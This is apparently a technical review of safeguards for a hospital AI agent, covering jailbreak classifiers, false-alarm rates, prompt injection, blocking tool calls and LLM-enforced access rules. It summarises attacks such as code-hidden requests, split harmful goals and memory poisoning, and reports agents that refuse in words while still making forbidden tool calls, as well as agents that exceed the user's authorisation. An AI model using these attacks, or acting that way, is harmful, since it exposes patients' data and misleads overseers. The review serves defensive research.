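The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older design, so the researchers put a filter that uses little computing in front of it. In the final system, a probe examines all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. For that traffic, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination catches more than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

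Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found about 1.8, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence does support the claim that the final system is about as robust as the exchange classifier while using a fortieth of the compute. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% may overstate the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic once Cunningham and colleagues had set its thresholds for their comparison. Expert attackers with automated tools, working outside the bounty programme, found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version.

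All of these results concern a narrow class of content, mainly information that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers do not check whether a user is allowed to read a record. For example, they are not trained to flag a request for a colleague's diagnosis, because it has nothing to do with weapons.

### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It will flag 95 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

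| | 1% of harmless requests flagged | 0.1% of harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 9% | About 49% |

In general, the share of alarms that are real is *qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*), where *q* is the share of requests that are attacks, *c* is the share of attacks caught and *f* is the share of harmless requests flagged. When attacks are rare, *f* matters far more than *c*. If the detector caught every attack but still flagged 1% of harmless requests, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

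At the hospital, with 2,000 questions a day and the same proportion of attacks, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms and 2 real ones each day. Staff who find that ten out of eleven alarms are false may start to dismiss them all. A 0.1% rate would produce about 2 false alarms and 2 real ones.

If the host checks every step, a false-alarm rate that seems tolerable for chat messages can interrupt many agent tasks. For example, if a harmless task involves ten tool calls and the detector wrongly flags 1% of calls, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

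For a given detector, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations. They then chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

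When the potential harm is extreme, a developer may accept many more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company's classifiers block requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. After outside researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

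The margin for biology was wider still. At the model's launch in June 2026, the classifiers caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that in August the company rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

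This matters to the hospital even if it builds no detector of its own. Anthropic says the update should interrupt certain uses less often, including interpreting laboratory results. Before the update, a physician's question about potassium could have triggered a safeguard designed to stop biological weapons, and the hospital could not have changed the threshold.

### Why a harmless-looking request can break a local rule

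Suppose an administrator politely writes, without any pretext, that she needs a named patient's diagnosis to complete a form. A physician could send the same sentence, and the agent should then answer it. Whether the request is a violation depends on the sender's role and the hospital's table of permitted fields, neither of which appears in the message. A general detector that flagged the sentence would therefore also flag much of the hospital's legitimate work.

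Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, so a classifier can often judge them from the text alone, but a patient's diagnosis is harmful only if the wrong person sees it. Dong and colleagues note that the rules a guardrail must enforce vary between countries, and that a company may apply looser privacy rules internally than in public. A supplier who trains one detector for all its customers can't build each customer's rules into it.

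Detectors can also flag harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a physician asking what dose of potassium is fatal so she can check a prescription. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one version of SelfDefend flagged 22% of harmless prompts that look toxic. Hospital staff ask about overdoses, poisons and injuries every day, so a detector may raise false alarms much more often for them than it does on general chat.

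The hospital could give a policy-reading model the table of fields along with the user's role. The role has to come from the login, because anyone can type that they are a physician. Even then, the model would be estimating an answer that ordinary code can look up. The detector is more useful for cases the table doesn't cover. For example, it might detect that the account of a physician on one ward is being used to ask about forty patients on another, or that a user is inventing an emergency to get an exception.

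### Choosing a model, a threshold and how much to examine

The evidence favours running a lightweight detector model on all traffic and a stronger one on whatever the first flags. The first detector must be set to miss very few attacks, because the second never checks the traffic it clears. Cunningham and colleagues set the first filter of their two-stage system to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but checking it again takes only some extra computing.

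*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a system that initially used a classifier to decide which messages needed protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier, protected every message, and had the model review each of its answers for harm.

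On fixed prompts, attacks on one small model succeeded 9.7% of the time with the new design, compared with 26.3% with the filtered design. For another small model, the rates were 4% and 14.7%. Attackers who could retry succeeded far more often. The new design also led the models to refuse many harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. The first model refused 19.6% of these prompts and the second refused 25.6%, compared with 9.6% and 8% without added protection.

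Researchers differ on whether the stronger detector should see the attacker's message. Bayoumi and colleagues showed their reviewer only the answer, so that the attacker could not use the message to argue with it. Cunningham and colleagues found that a detector that doesn't see the message misses answers in disguised language. The argument for including the message seems stronger if the detector only classifies. When Wang and colleagues gave language-model detectors 203 prompt injections, none of the detectors abandoned its task, although they recognised only a modest share of the injections as attacks.

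To set the threshold, the hospital needs harmless requests from its own staff. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm in 1,000 requests, so a test on a few hundred can't distinguish it from 0.5%. At 2,000 questions a day, two working weeks would supply 20,000 requests, and a 0.1% rate would produce about 20 false alarms. The detector can run silently during that time, as Anthropic's successor system did for a month on live traffic. A reviewer then checks the flagged requests, since a few may be real attacks. The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag, because a request for confirmation disrupts a physician's work less than a refusal.

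The remaining choice is whether the detector judges each message alone or the whole session. Checking each message alone is quick and can stop an obvious attack before the agent acts. But an administrator could ask, in separate messages, which department treated a colleague, how long the stay lasted and which drugs the pharmacy billed. Each question might pass as routine billing work even though the answers together suggest a diagnosis.

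Having the agent's own model check the session can reduce the compute needed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude for a short safety assessment of the conversation after each response. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a brief instruction and a few words of output. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another detector, so they don't account for attacks that both missed.

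The assessment comes after the response, which is too late if the response has already triggered a tool call. A hospital using this method would have to hold each sensitive call until the assessment was complete. The assessing model would also have the attacker's messages in its context, which Bayoumi and colleagues tried to avoid.

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so detecting it requires keeping records of them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that looks for such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. The service has been in public beta since November and is for customers who don't allow Anthropic to retain their data. It would keep patients' data away from Anthropic, but the hospital would still be storing conversations that contain diagnoses and would have to restrict who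 can read them.

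## Rejecting a request while the agent is already working

If a detector flags a chat message in time, the host can prevent harm by withholding the reply. An agent may have searched records or sent mail before a request is flagged, so the host has to deal with the steps the agent has taken as well as those still to come.

### When a refusal comes too late

Suppose an administrator claims an emergency and asks the hospital assistant to email her a colleague's diagnosis. The agent searches the record, which brings the diagnosis into its context, and sends the email. A filter then replaces the agent's final answer with "I can't help with that," but the administrator already has the diagnosis in her inbox.

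Blocking the mail call would have kept the diagnosis out of her inbox, but blocking the record search would also have kept it out of the agent's context.

Some software allows this delay by default. One of OpenAI's agent toolkits checks the user's message while the agent runs to save time, and its documentation warns that the agent may already have used tools when a check flags the message. Developers can make the agent wait for the checks instead, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent before they finish would be too costly or risky. The hospital could also let the model start planning but hold every tool call until the check finishes.

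The model's own refusal can also come too late. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes open-weight models that refused a harmful request in writing after they had issued the search. Training models on written refusals sometimes also stopped them from making harmful tool calls, but it made two models, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stop calling tools for harmless requests too.

### Choosing a response

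The host has several options besides refusing.

| Response | Where it suits the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | An administrator asks for a diagnosis | An honest user gets nothing if the flag is wrong |
| Give a limited answer | An administrator posting an invoice asks for an address and a diagnosis, and gets the address | The host must separate the permitted part reliably |
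| Remove the suspect text and go on | A referral letter mixes clinical findings with instructions to the agent | The filter may miss an instruction or delete medical content |
| Tighten later checks | A message looks odd, but the agent has not tried anything forbidden | Harmless steps take longer |
| Withdraw tools | The agent tries to send mail after reading a suspicious letter | The physician's task may need those tools |
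| Ask a person | An unusual request may be a real emergency | The person may approve it without looking closely |
| End the session | The agent keeps trying forbidden calls | Work is lost, and an attacker can start again |

Whether to refuse a request depends partly on who seems to be attacking. If the hospital refused every request that involved a suspicious referral letter, the letter's author could stop a physician from working. Removing the suspicious text or withdrawing the mail tool lets the physician continue. When the administrator is the suspect, the host can refuse the administrator's request without hurting anyone else.

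*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that chooses between a hard and a soft refusal. One model call identifies how a request is disguised, for example as nested role-play, and retrieves up to two stored rules about that disguise. A second call chooses a hard refusal for requests to decode a hidden harmful request or to provide harmful instructions that someone could carry out, and a soft refusal, which the model words normally, for lower risks. If no rule applies, the model answers as usual.

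After each answer, the system judges whether an attack succeeded and, if so, writes a new rule about how the attack disguised its request. On Qwen2.5-7B, the system cut the success rate of an attack that hides requests in code from 57% to 1.4%. It made about three times as many model calls and took 43% longer.

Hu and Hooi tested their method only in chat. Its drawback for an agent is that the system learns a rule only after an attack has worked, which in the hospital could mean after a diagnosis has leaked. The system also refused more harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Its refusal rate on these rose from 3.6% to 9.6% once it had rules for four kinds of attack. Hu and Hooi nevertheless state in their abstract that over-refusal does not increase.

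A system can also block a single action and let the agent continue its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

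Letting the agent retry after a blocked call makes false alarms easier to tolerate. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If those errors were independent, a harmless task with 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical, whereas a retry usually adds little work.

The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A hospital classifier could make the same mistake by treating "sort out this patient's discharge" as permission to email the full record to a care home.

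### Asking a person

Approval is useful only if the right person gives it. A physician can say whether she meant to email the author of a referral letter. But asking the administrator to confirm her own claim of an emergency doesn't verify it, so a supervisor or the data steward should confirm it.

People also miss many dangerous commands. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports on an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was justifying a change to its default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that third parties also tested the classifier and that it matched or outperformed human approval on every measure.

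These results concern developers who click through many prompts. A data steward who sees two requests a day, each stating the patient, the field and the reason, may do much better. The hospital can test this by planting a few improper requests and counting how many the steward approves.

### Raising the level of checking after a flag

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these responses. Its system is built into the host, so a flag at one step can change the checks at the next.

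If a referral letter contained a hidden instruction, SafeHarness would first try to remove it. It would strip invisible characters, search for known attack phrases and, if it found one, use a separate model to delete commands aimed at the agent and keep the facts. It would then mark the letter as untrusted.

Fixed rules give each proposed tool call a risk score from 0 to 1. Calls below 0.3 normally go ahead, calls at 0.7 or above are blocked, and a judge model examines the rest. After the agent receives untrusted text, the judge also examines the next call if it scores below 0.3. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, the judge examines calls below 0.3 from then on.

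If the judge is unsure, it has to decide whether the user's request or injected text caused the call. If it attributes the call to injected text, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores files and memory from the last checkpoint, and withdraws a class of tools. It withdraws destructive tools first, then network tools, then tools that execute code, and finally tools that write. After five safe actions in a row, it restores one class.

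Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, without an attack and with five kinds of attack. The table shows results for the simplest of their three agent designs, running DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning.

| Protection | Attack success | Attacked tasks completed safely | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 45.6% | 0 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 38.7% | 55.7% | 0 |
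| Filter on input and output | 45.0% | 49.9% | 88 |
| Pattern detection and a check of the agent's reasoning | 44.8% | 49.5% | 168 |
| SafeHarness | 26.4% | 67.5% | 1,152 |

SafeHarness did best, but more than a quarter of attacks on it still succeeded. The table compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from tightening checks after a flag. The tools were simulated, and no attacker adapted to the system. In a design where a second model criticised each action, the share of tasks that got a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

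One test shows why removing suspect text isn't enough. A user asked the agent to share a customer list with a marketing agency, and the file contained an instruction to send the list elsewhere. SafeHarness removed the instruction, but the agent still tried to email the list to the attacker's address. A later rule blocked the email, and the agent then shared the file as the user had asked.

Removing text is also risky in a hospital because genuine referral letters are full of commands, such as "repeat the potassium in two days", and a filter might delete one. Anthropic's coding agent leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning. Doing the same in a hospital would keep the medical content but also leave the attacker's instruction in the context.

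SafeHarness withdraws tools in an order that suits a coding agent better than a hospital assistant. At its strictest level the agent can still read, and reading a diagnosis may be what the attacker wants. The hospital would need to rank its read tools by the fields they return and withdraw access to diagnoses before, for example, the ability to save a draft. Checkpoints are also limited, because restoring a file doesn't recall an email the agent has already sent.

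Restoring tools automatically also helps a patient attacker, who could make five harmless requests and try again. For sensitive fields, it would be safer to keep the restriction until the session ends or someone reviews the flag.

### How much a refusal should reveal

A clear reason for a rejection helps an honest user. The message "Administrators can't view diagnoses here. The ward physician can help" tells an administrator what to do next. It reveals little to an attacker, since staff are already allowed to know the hospital's access rules. But a message saying that a claim of an emergency scored 0.83 on the jailbreak detector would help an attacker adjust the next attempt.

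A refusal can also disclose facts about a patient. "You can't view this patient's psychiatric notes" reveals that the notes exist, so the host should give the same reply whether or not the restricted field contains anything.

Hu and Hooi's hard refusal starts with a fixed sentence, must be under 80 words, must not repeat or paraphrase the request, and offers a safe alternative. But a model still writes everything after that sentence. If a diagnosis is already in the model's context, the model could mention it while explaining why it can't share it. For restricted fields, ordinary code should produce the whole message.

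The agent may need more detail about the rejection than the user does, because it has to find a permitted way to finish the task. But a manipulated agent could pass that detail on or use it to plan another attempt. The host can tell the agent which action failed and which alternatives are allowed, and keep the detector's score and the matched rule in a restricted log. A reference number in the user's message would let support staff find the log entry.

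### Safe answers that hide unsafe steps

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, measured what happens inside an agent when its final answer looks safe. They classified 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences by the part of an agent that each targets or protects, then tested 16 defences on an agent with tools, document retrieval and memory. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the final answers, and Qwen also chose the tools by default.

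With no defence, Llama gave harmful help on 2.5% of 200 plainly worded harmful prompts. On another set of 50 harmful requests disguised by nine jailbreak methods, the rate averaged 34% and reached 76% with one method. Testing only plain requests would therefore have made the agent look much safer than it was.

The next table shows the over-refusal rates of some defences and the delays they add. The rates come from 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. The delays are averages per prompt on the researchers' own hardware.

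| Defence | Jailbreak success, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen / Llama | Delay, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 2.4% / 8.0% | 72 s / 14 s |
| Self-Reminder (added safety instructions) | 6.4% | 4.8% / 22.0% | 67 s / 15 s |
| Self-Eval (a self-check by the model) | 17.8% | 4.4% / 5.2% | 73 s / 14 s |
| Erase-and-Check (repeated checks with words removed) | 21.1% | 2.8% / 46.8% | 86 s / 19 s |
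| JBShield (changes to the model's internal state) | 3.6% | 39.6% / 87.6% | 53 s / 11 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 825 s / 59 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% / 100% | 71 s / 14 s |

Prompt Guard stopped every attack because it refused every prompt, including the harmless ones. A defence called Robust Aligned also refused all the harmless prompts. Prompt Guard let about 60% of attacks through in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, so the way Mia and colleagues configured it probably explains much of the difference.

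Mia and colleagues also ranked the defences by security, usefulness and speed, with equal weight. The agent with no added defence came third for Qwen and second for Llama. But the security scores in this ranking came from the plain prompts, which the models mostly refused anyway, so stopping jailbreaks did little to raise a defence's rank.

For the agent-level tests, Mia and colleagues used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with tools. One attack, TRACE, splits a harmful goal into smaller tasks and revises its approach using feedback. Another, AgenticRed, automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. A language model judged the plans, tool interactions and final answers.

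| Condition (Llama) | Final attack success | Unsafe planning | Unsafe tool interactions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 13.46% | 26.00% | 75.00% | 32 s |
| TRACE | 11.54% | 91.49% | 68.42% | 122 s |
| TRACE with Self-Reminder | 11.54% | 89.36% | 80.77% | 122 s |
| TRACE with Erase-and-Check | 1.92% | 89.58% | 78.95% | 130 s |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.62% | 78.57% | 503 s |
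| AgenticRed | 25.00% | 35.14% | 60.61% | 338 s |
| AgenticRed with Self-Eval | 0% | 26.09% | 60.00% | 573 s |

TRACE raised unsafe planning from 26.00% to 91.49%, but its final success rate was slightly below that of the same tasks with no jailbreak, so looking only at final answers would miss its effect. Self-Eval cut final success to 0% but left unsafe planning at 93.62%. The small increase is not evidence that the self-check made planning worse, because the percentages are consistent with 43 and 44 unsafe plans out of 47, a difference of one plan.

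An unsafe plan also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Most of the tool interactions were unsafe even when few final answers were, but the share of unsafe interactions was slightly lower under TRACE than with no jailbreak, so these figures don't show that the attack made the agent's actions worse.

The third attack, MINJA, plants harmful text in the agent's long-term memory through ordinary-looking queries. The agent retrieved the planted text in every attacked condition. Self-Eval again reduced the attack's final success rate, from 17.31% to 0%, but about 96% of the memory was still unsafe. In a hospital, such text could influence another user's session after the agent had refused the first user.

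Self-Eval added less than a second on ordinary prompts but roughly quadrupled the delay under TRACE. A hospital that measured the delay only on routine questions would underestimate how slow the assistant could become during an attack.

### What small models can show about stronger ones

The main lesson from Mia and colleagues applies to models of any size, because a check that runs after a tool call can't prevent that call. Frontier models have also refused requests in their text while attempting the forbidden calls, as GPT-5.2 did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

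The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Hu and Hooi compared two small models with Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash, all without a defence. Gemini was far less vulnerable to the attack that hides requests in code, which succeeded 5.1% of the time on Gemini, compared with 57% and 58% on the small models. It was about as vulnerable as the small models to an attack based on nested fiction, which succeeded 25.7% of the time on Gemini and 14.6% and 28.0% on the small models.

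The effects of defences also vary between models. Erase-and-Check refuses 2.8% of harmless prompts with one small model and 46.8% with another, so neither figure is a good prediction for a frontier model. Small models may also fail at a harmful task because they can't manage all its steps, and a test that checks only final answers can count this failure as safe behaviour. A more capable agent with the same unsafe plan might succeed.

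Even for a single model, chat results are a poor guide to how it will refuse requests when it has tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in how models refuse appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. The hospital should therefore test the model it will deploy, with the tools and standing instructions it will have in deployment.

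### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs to know the order of events, including whether the agent refused before or after it read the data. A transcript of questions and answers doesn't provide this, so the log for each session should record, with timestamps, every proposed tool call and its arguments, whether it ran, and which fields it returned. It should also record and timestamp each flag, the host's response, and any change to memory or permissions.

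The most useful measure is the share of refused requests in which a forbidden call had already run. Suppose the assistant refuses all 100 improper requests, but the record search ran first in 20 of them. The final attack success rate is 0%, even though the agent read restricted data in 20% of cases. The reviewer should also ask for separate counts of attempted forbidden calls, completed forbidden calls, and cases in which the data left the system. A gap between attempted and completed calls shows how much the hospital relies on its blocks instead of the model.

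An agent can have a low rate of unsafe calls simply because it doesn't use its tools much, so these counts need to be read alongside results on harmless tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that Command R 7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

If a system changes its behaviour after a flag, the reviewer should also ask how many steps pass before the change takes effect, how often honest users lose tools, and how long they wait to get them back. The log can usually record which fields the agent read without recording their values. If it included the values, an administrator could also find a colleague's diagnosis there.

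## Enforcing field rules with a language model

A table of permitted fields protects patients only if something applies it to every query. The hospital can use a language model to do this in several ways. It can write the table into the agent's own prompt and rely on the agent to follow it. It can give the table to a second model that checks each query the agent proposes. Or it can have a model translate the table into a short program that compares the fields a query needs with the fields the user's role may read.

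In all of these designs, the rules can stay in ordinary language, so the data steward can change one without waiting for a programmer. But a model can misapply a rule.

### The GuardAgent experiment

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared these designs in a setting much like the hospital's, using models of that time such as GPT-4. The agent to be protected, EHRAgent, answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing and running code that reads ten tables of records.

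The EICU-AC benchmark pairs each question with one of three roles (physician, nursing or general administration) and lists the tables and columns the answer requires. If the role is not allowed to read any one of them, the correct response is a denial. Of the 316 examples, 162 are forbidden and 154 are permitted. The researchers used only questions that EHRAgent could answer correctly without any rules, so that later failures would mostly come from the access control.

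The permissions are somewhat artificial. ChatGPT proposed an access level for each role and column, and clinicians checked its suggestions. Where ChatGPT suggested limited access for physicians and nurses, the researchers gave them none, so the benchmark would have enough forbidden questions for those roles. A real hospital wouldn't copy these permissions, but they can still be used to test whether a guard follows the rules it is given.

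GuardAgent checks requests by writing a program. It receives the rules, the user's role and question, and EHRAgent's log, which includes the code EHRAgent wrote. A model plans the check, then writes Python code with one list of what the role may read and another of what EHRAgent's code reads. A ready-made function compares the lists and returns anything the code reads that the role may not. If it returns anything, GuardAgent denies the request.

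The table shows the results with GPT-4. The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Design | Forbidden requests caught (of 162) | Permitted requests wrongly denied (of 154) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a content-safety model | 5 | 0 | 50.3% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 147 | 45 | 81.0% |
| Second model as checker | 162 | 8 | 97.5% |
| Generated code (GuardAgent) | 158 | 0 | 98.7% |

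Llama Guard caught only 3.1% of the forbidden requests because it looks for harmful content, and a question about a diagnosis contains none.

Putting the rules in the prompt blocked most forbidden requests but severely impaired the agent's ordinary work. EHRAgent correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions, about 5 of 154. It wrongly denied 45 of them, and it let roughly 100 others through but still failed to answer them correctly. The long list of rules seems to have interfered with the task. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model, the agent answered 59.7% correctly, which is still far too low for a hospital.

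Choosing between the other two designs is harder. Xiang and colleagues favour generated code, which had the higher accuracy, but it let through 4 forbidden requests and the checker let through none. The checker's only mistakes were 8 wrong denials, which inconvenience staff but expose no data. These differences are small, and a design that catches all 162 forbidden requests in the test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 2%. The code had a clearer advantage in explaining its denials. It caught the request and identified every forbidden column in 97.5% of the forbidden cases, compared with 67.9% for the checker. A host needs to know which columns are forbidden to return the permitted part of an answer.

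The paper also reports that EHRAgent answered 100% of permitted questions correctly under the checker. That figure can't be right, because about 8 questions were wrongly denied, and the paper's definition counts those as failures.

A more important limitation is that the guard ran after EHRAgent had read the data. It examined a log that already contained the agent's answer, so a denial only kept that answer from the user. To stop the agent from reading restricted data, the hospital would need to run the guard after the agent writes a query but before the query executes. The design allows this because the guard requires the agent's code but not the result.

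### Where the errors came from

In one case, a nurse asked a question that required both the medication and diagnosis tables. The rules did not give nurses access to diagnoses. The checking model incorrectly included the diagnosis table when it listed the tables open to nurses, and it approved the request. Nurses in real hospitals often see diagnoses, so the model may have followed its general knowledge instead of the written rule.

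Another error involved the identifier for a patient's stay in intensive care, a column that appears in several tables. Administrators had permission to read it in the table of patients but not in the table of vital signs, where the checker failed to mark it as forbidden. Generated code avoids this confusion by storing each column under the name of its table.

But a model still has to copy the rules into the program and work out which columns the agent's code reads. If it leaves a table off the list of required data, the program will compare the wrong lists without showing an error. The model also depends on the ready-made function and the worked example; without them, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. Of the 316 programs, 29 did not run at first, and automatic repair fixed only 9 of them, so a host has to deny access if the guard crashes.

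*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by having a model write the policy program once, before deployment. The system can ask the operator about ambiguous rules. It tests the program and uses a verifier to prove that the program meets a set of formal conditions. The same program then checks every action. In the experiments, however, a model still extracted the program's inputs, such as the user's role, from the agent's data, and the proof does not cover that step. If the model misidentifies an administrator as a physician, a correct program will still approve the administrator's request for a diagnosis.

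Generated code also works less well when it is hard to decide which rule applies. Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on a web agent with six rules, such as a ban on car rental for users without a driving licence. With GPT-4, GuardAgent caught 80 of 100 violations, compared with 65 for the checker. GuardAgent had particular trouble with a broad rule about films, music and videos, because it didn't connect some requests with it. The hospital would have the same difficulty deciding whether "Can she manage at home?" belongs to the task of arranging a home visit.

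### Separating the writer of a query from its checker

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) studied access rules on a larger scale. They started from Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions that a model must answer by writing a query in the database language SQL. For each database, they created one role that can read everything, one that can read some of the tables, one that can read selected columns in all tables, and one that can read very little. This produced about 19,600 examples from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD. They labelled each example with ordinary code that compared the columns needed with those the role may read.

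The researchers tried three settings. In the direct setting, one model sees the question and the policy and either writes a query or refuses. In the two-step setting, a generator writes the query without seeing the policy, and a verifier then compares the query with the policy. In the trained setting, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on Spider examples to teach them when to refuse.

The table gives the F1 score for refusals when the prompt contained no worked examples. F1 combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. A perfect score is 1.

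| Model writing the query | Spider: direct | Spider: two-step | Spider: trained | BIRD: direct | BIRD: two-step | BIRD: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | 0.701 | 0.852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | – | 0.757 | 0.851 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

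The two-step design helped every model in the table, Mistral most. But GPT-4o-mini was the verifier in these runs, so much of Mistral's gain came from having a stronger model make the decision. When Mistral checked its own queries on Spider, it scored only 0.661. With worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored higher in the direct setting (0.832) than in two steps (0.775).

Errors are still common even at the better scores. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the two-step system let through about 14% of forbidden requests on Spider. On BIRD it let through about 5%, but more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong.

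Training worked well only on familiar data. Mistral scored 0.933 on Spider, which it was trained on, but 0.663 on BIRD. The trained models also wrote correct queries more often on Spider than the untrained ones, so training is attractive if the database rarely changes. A hospital that adds tables every few months would have to retest the model each time, and perhaps retrain it.

Long policies hurt performance in every setting. For the two-step system on BIRD, F1 fell from 0.904 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.690 with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of forbidden requests let through rose from 5.5% to 33%. This conflicts with their recall figure of 97.4% for long policies, which implies that fewer than 3% got through. The fall in precision, from 0.863 to 0.534, is consistent with the F1 scores and suggests that the verifier's main error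 was refusing permitted requests. The hospital could shorten the policy by giving the verifier only the rows for the user's role.

Smaller models sometimes failed by writing "Access Denied" and then producing the query anyway. If the host runs any SQL it finds in a reply, it will run that query despite the refusal.

### What newer models change

Newer models follow access rules much better than older ones, though still far from perfectly. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put each role's policy in the prompt and measured violations and over-refusals. A violation is a query that breaks the policy or answers a question the model should have refused. Each cell in the table gives violations and then over-refusals, as percentages of all requests. LiveSQLBench has larger databases and includes requests to change data.

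| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 0.9 | 35.3 / 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 33.6 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 0.1 | 45.2 / 2.8 |

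The gap between the two DeepSeek versions suggests that reasoning before answering matters a great deal. All of these models are at least a year old, and today's strongest may well do better, but a newer model is not always safer. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of tests for GPT-5.3 and 8.0% for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.3 did better on text. A hospital should therefore rerun its tests whenever the model changes.

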